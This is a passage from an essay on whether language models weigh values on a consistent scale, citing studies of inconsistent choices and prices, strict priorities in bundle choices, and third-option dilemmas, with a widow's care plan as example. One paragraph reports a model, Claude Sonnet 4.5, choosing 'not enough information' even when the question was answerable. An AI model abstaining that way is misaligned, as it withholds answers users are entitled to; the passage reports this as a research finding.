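If a single utility lies behind a model's answers, different ways of asking should produce answers that agree. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* compares models' choices between two gambles with the prices they put on each. The choices and prices conflicted 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of these conflicts, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds similar inconsistency when models estimate what someone else wants.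 It tests whether any single utility in dollars fits their answers to several kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. An agency that let a model guess the widow's exchange rate could therefore get a different rate by asking in another way.

### Hidden exchange rates or forced answers?

The critics are right that a model's published exchange rates are not fixed, since a rate can more than double when the task changes. The broad order of outcomes is much more stable, but outcomes can have a stable order without being measured in a common unit.

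The weighing can still do harm. The training program adds rewards together, and a deployed model often has to act without a neutral option. Each time, it weighs values on a common scale, even if no single exchange rate lies behind all its choices. If it recommends physiotherapy when writing a care plan and lunch when chatting, the widow bears the result of whichever rate applied that day.

Models may also apply a strict priority, with no exchange rate between goods. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles she would prefer. Suppose the widow ranks lunch with a friend first, then choir, a walk and a card game. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would prefer lunch and cards to choir and a walk, since she ranks lunch above choir but a walk above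 cards. In almost every such case, the models chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They rarely mentioned that they were assuming a priority the ranking didn't establish.

Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. On others, it helped one model but led another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose that answer even when the ranking settled the question. So a planner with this option still needs testing on easy choices as well as hard ones.

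Sometimes a model can avoid the conflict by finding a third option, as Grisez advises people to do. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered twelve models a compromise and a reframed option alongside the two sides of each dilemma. All twelve chose these alternatives more often when the prompt told them to consider ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. The agency could therefore instruct its planner to look for such options before it weighs anything. For example, the clinic may have a free appointment on Thursday morning, which would let the widow do her physiotherapy and still get to lunch.
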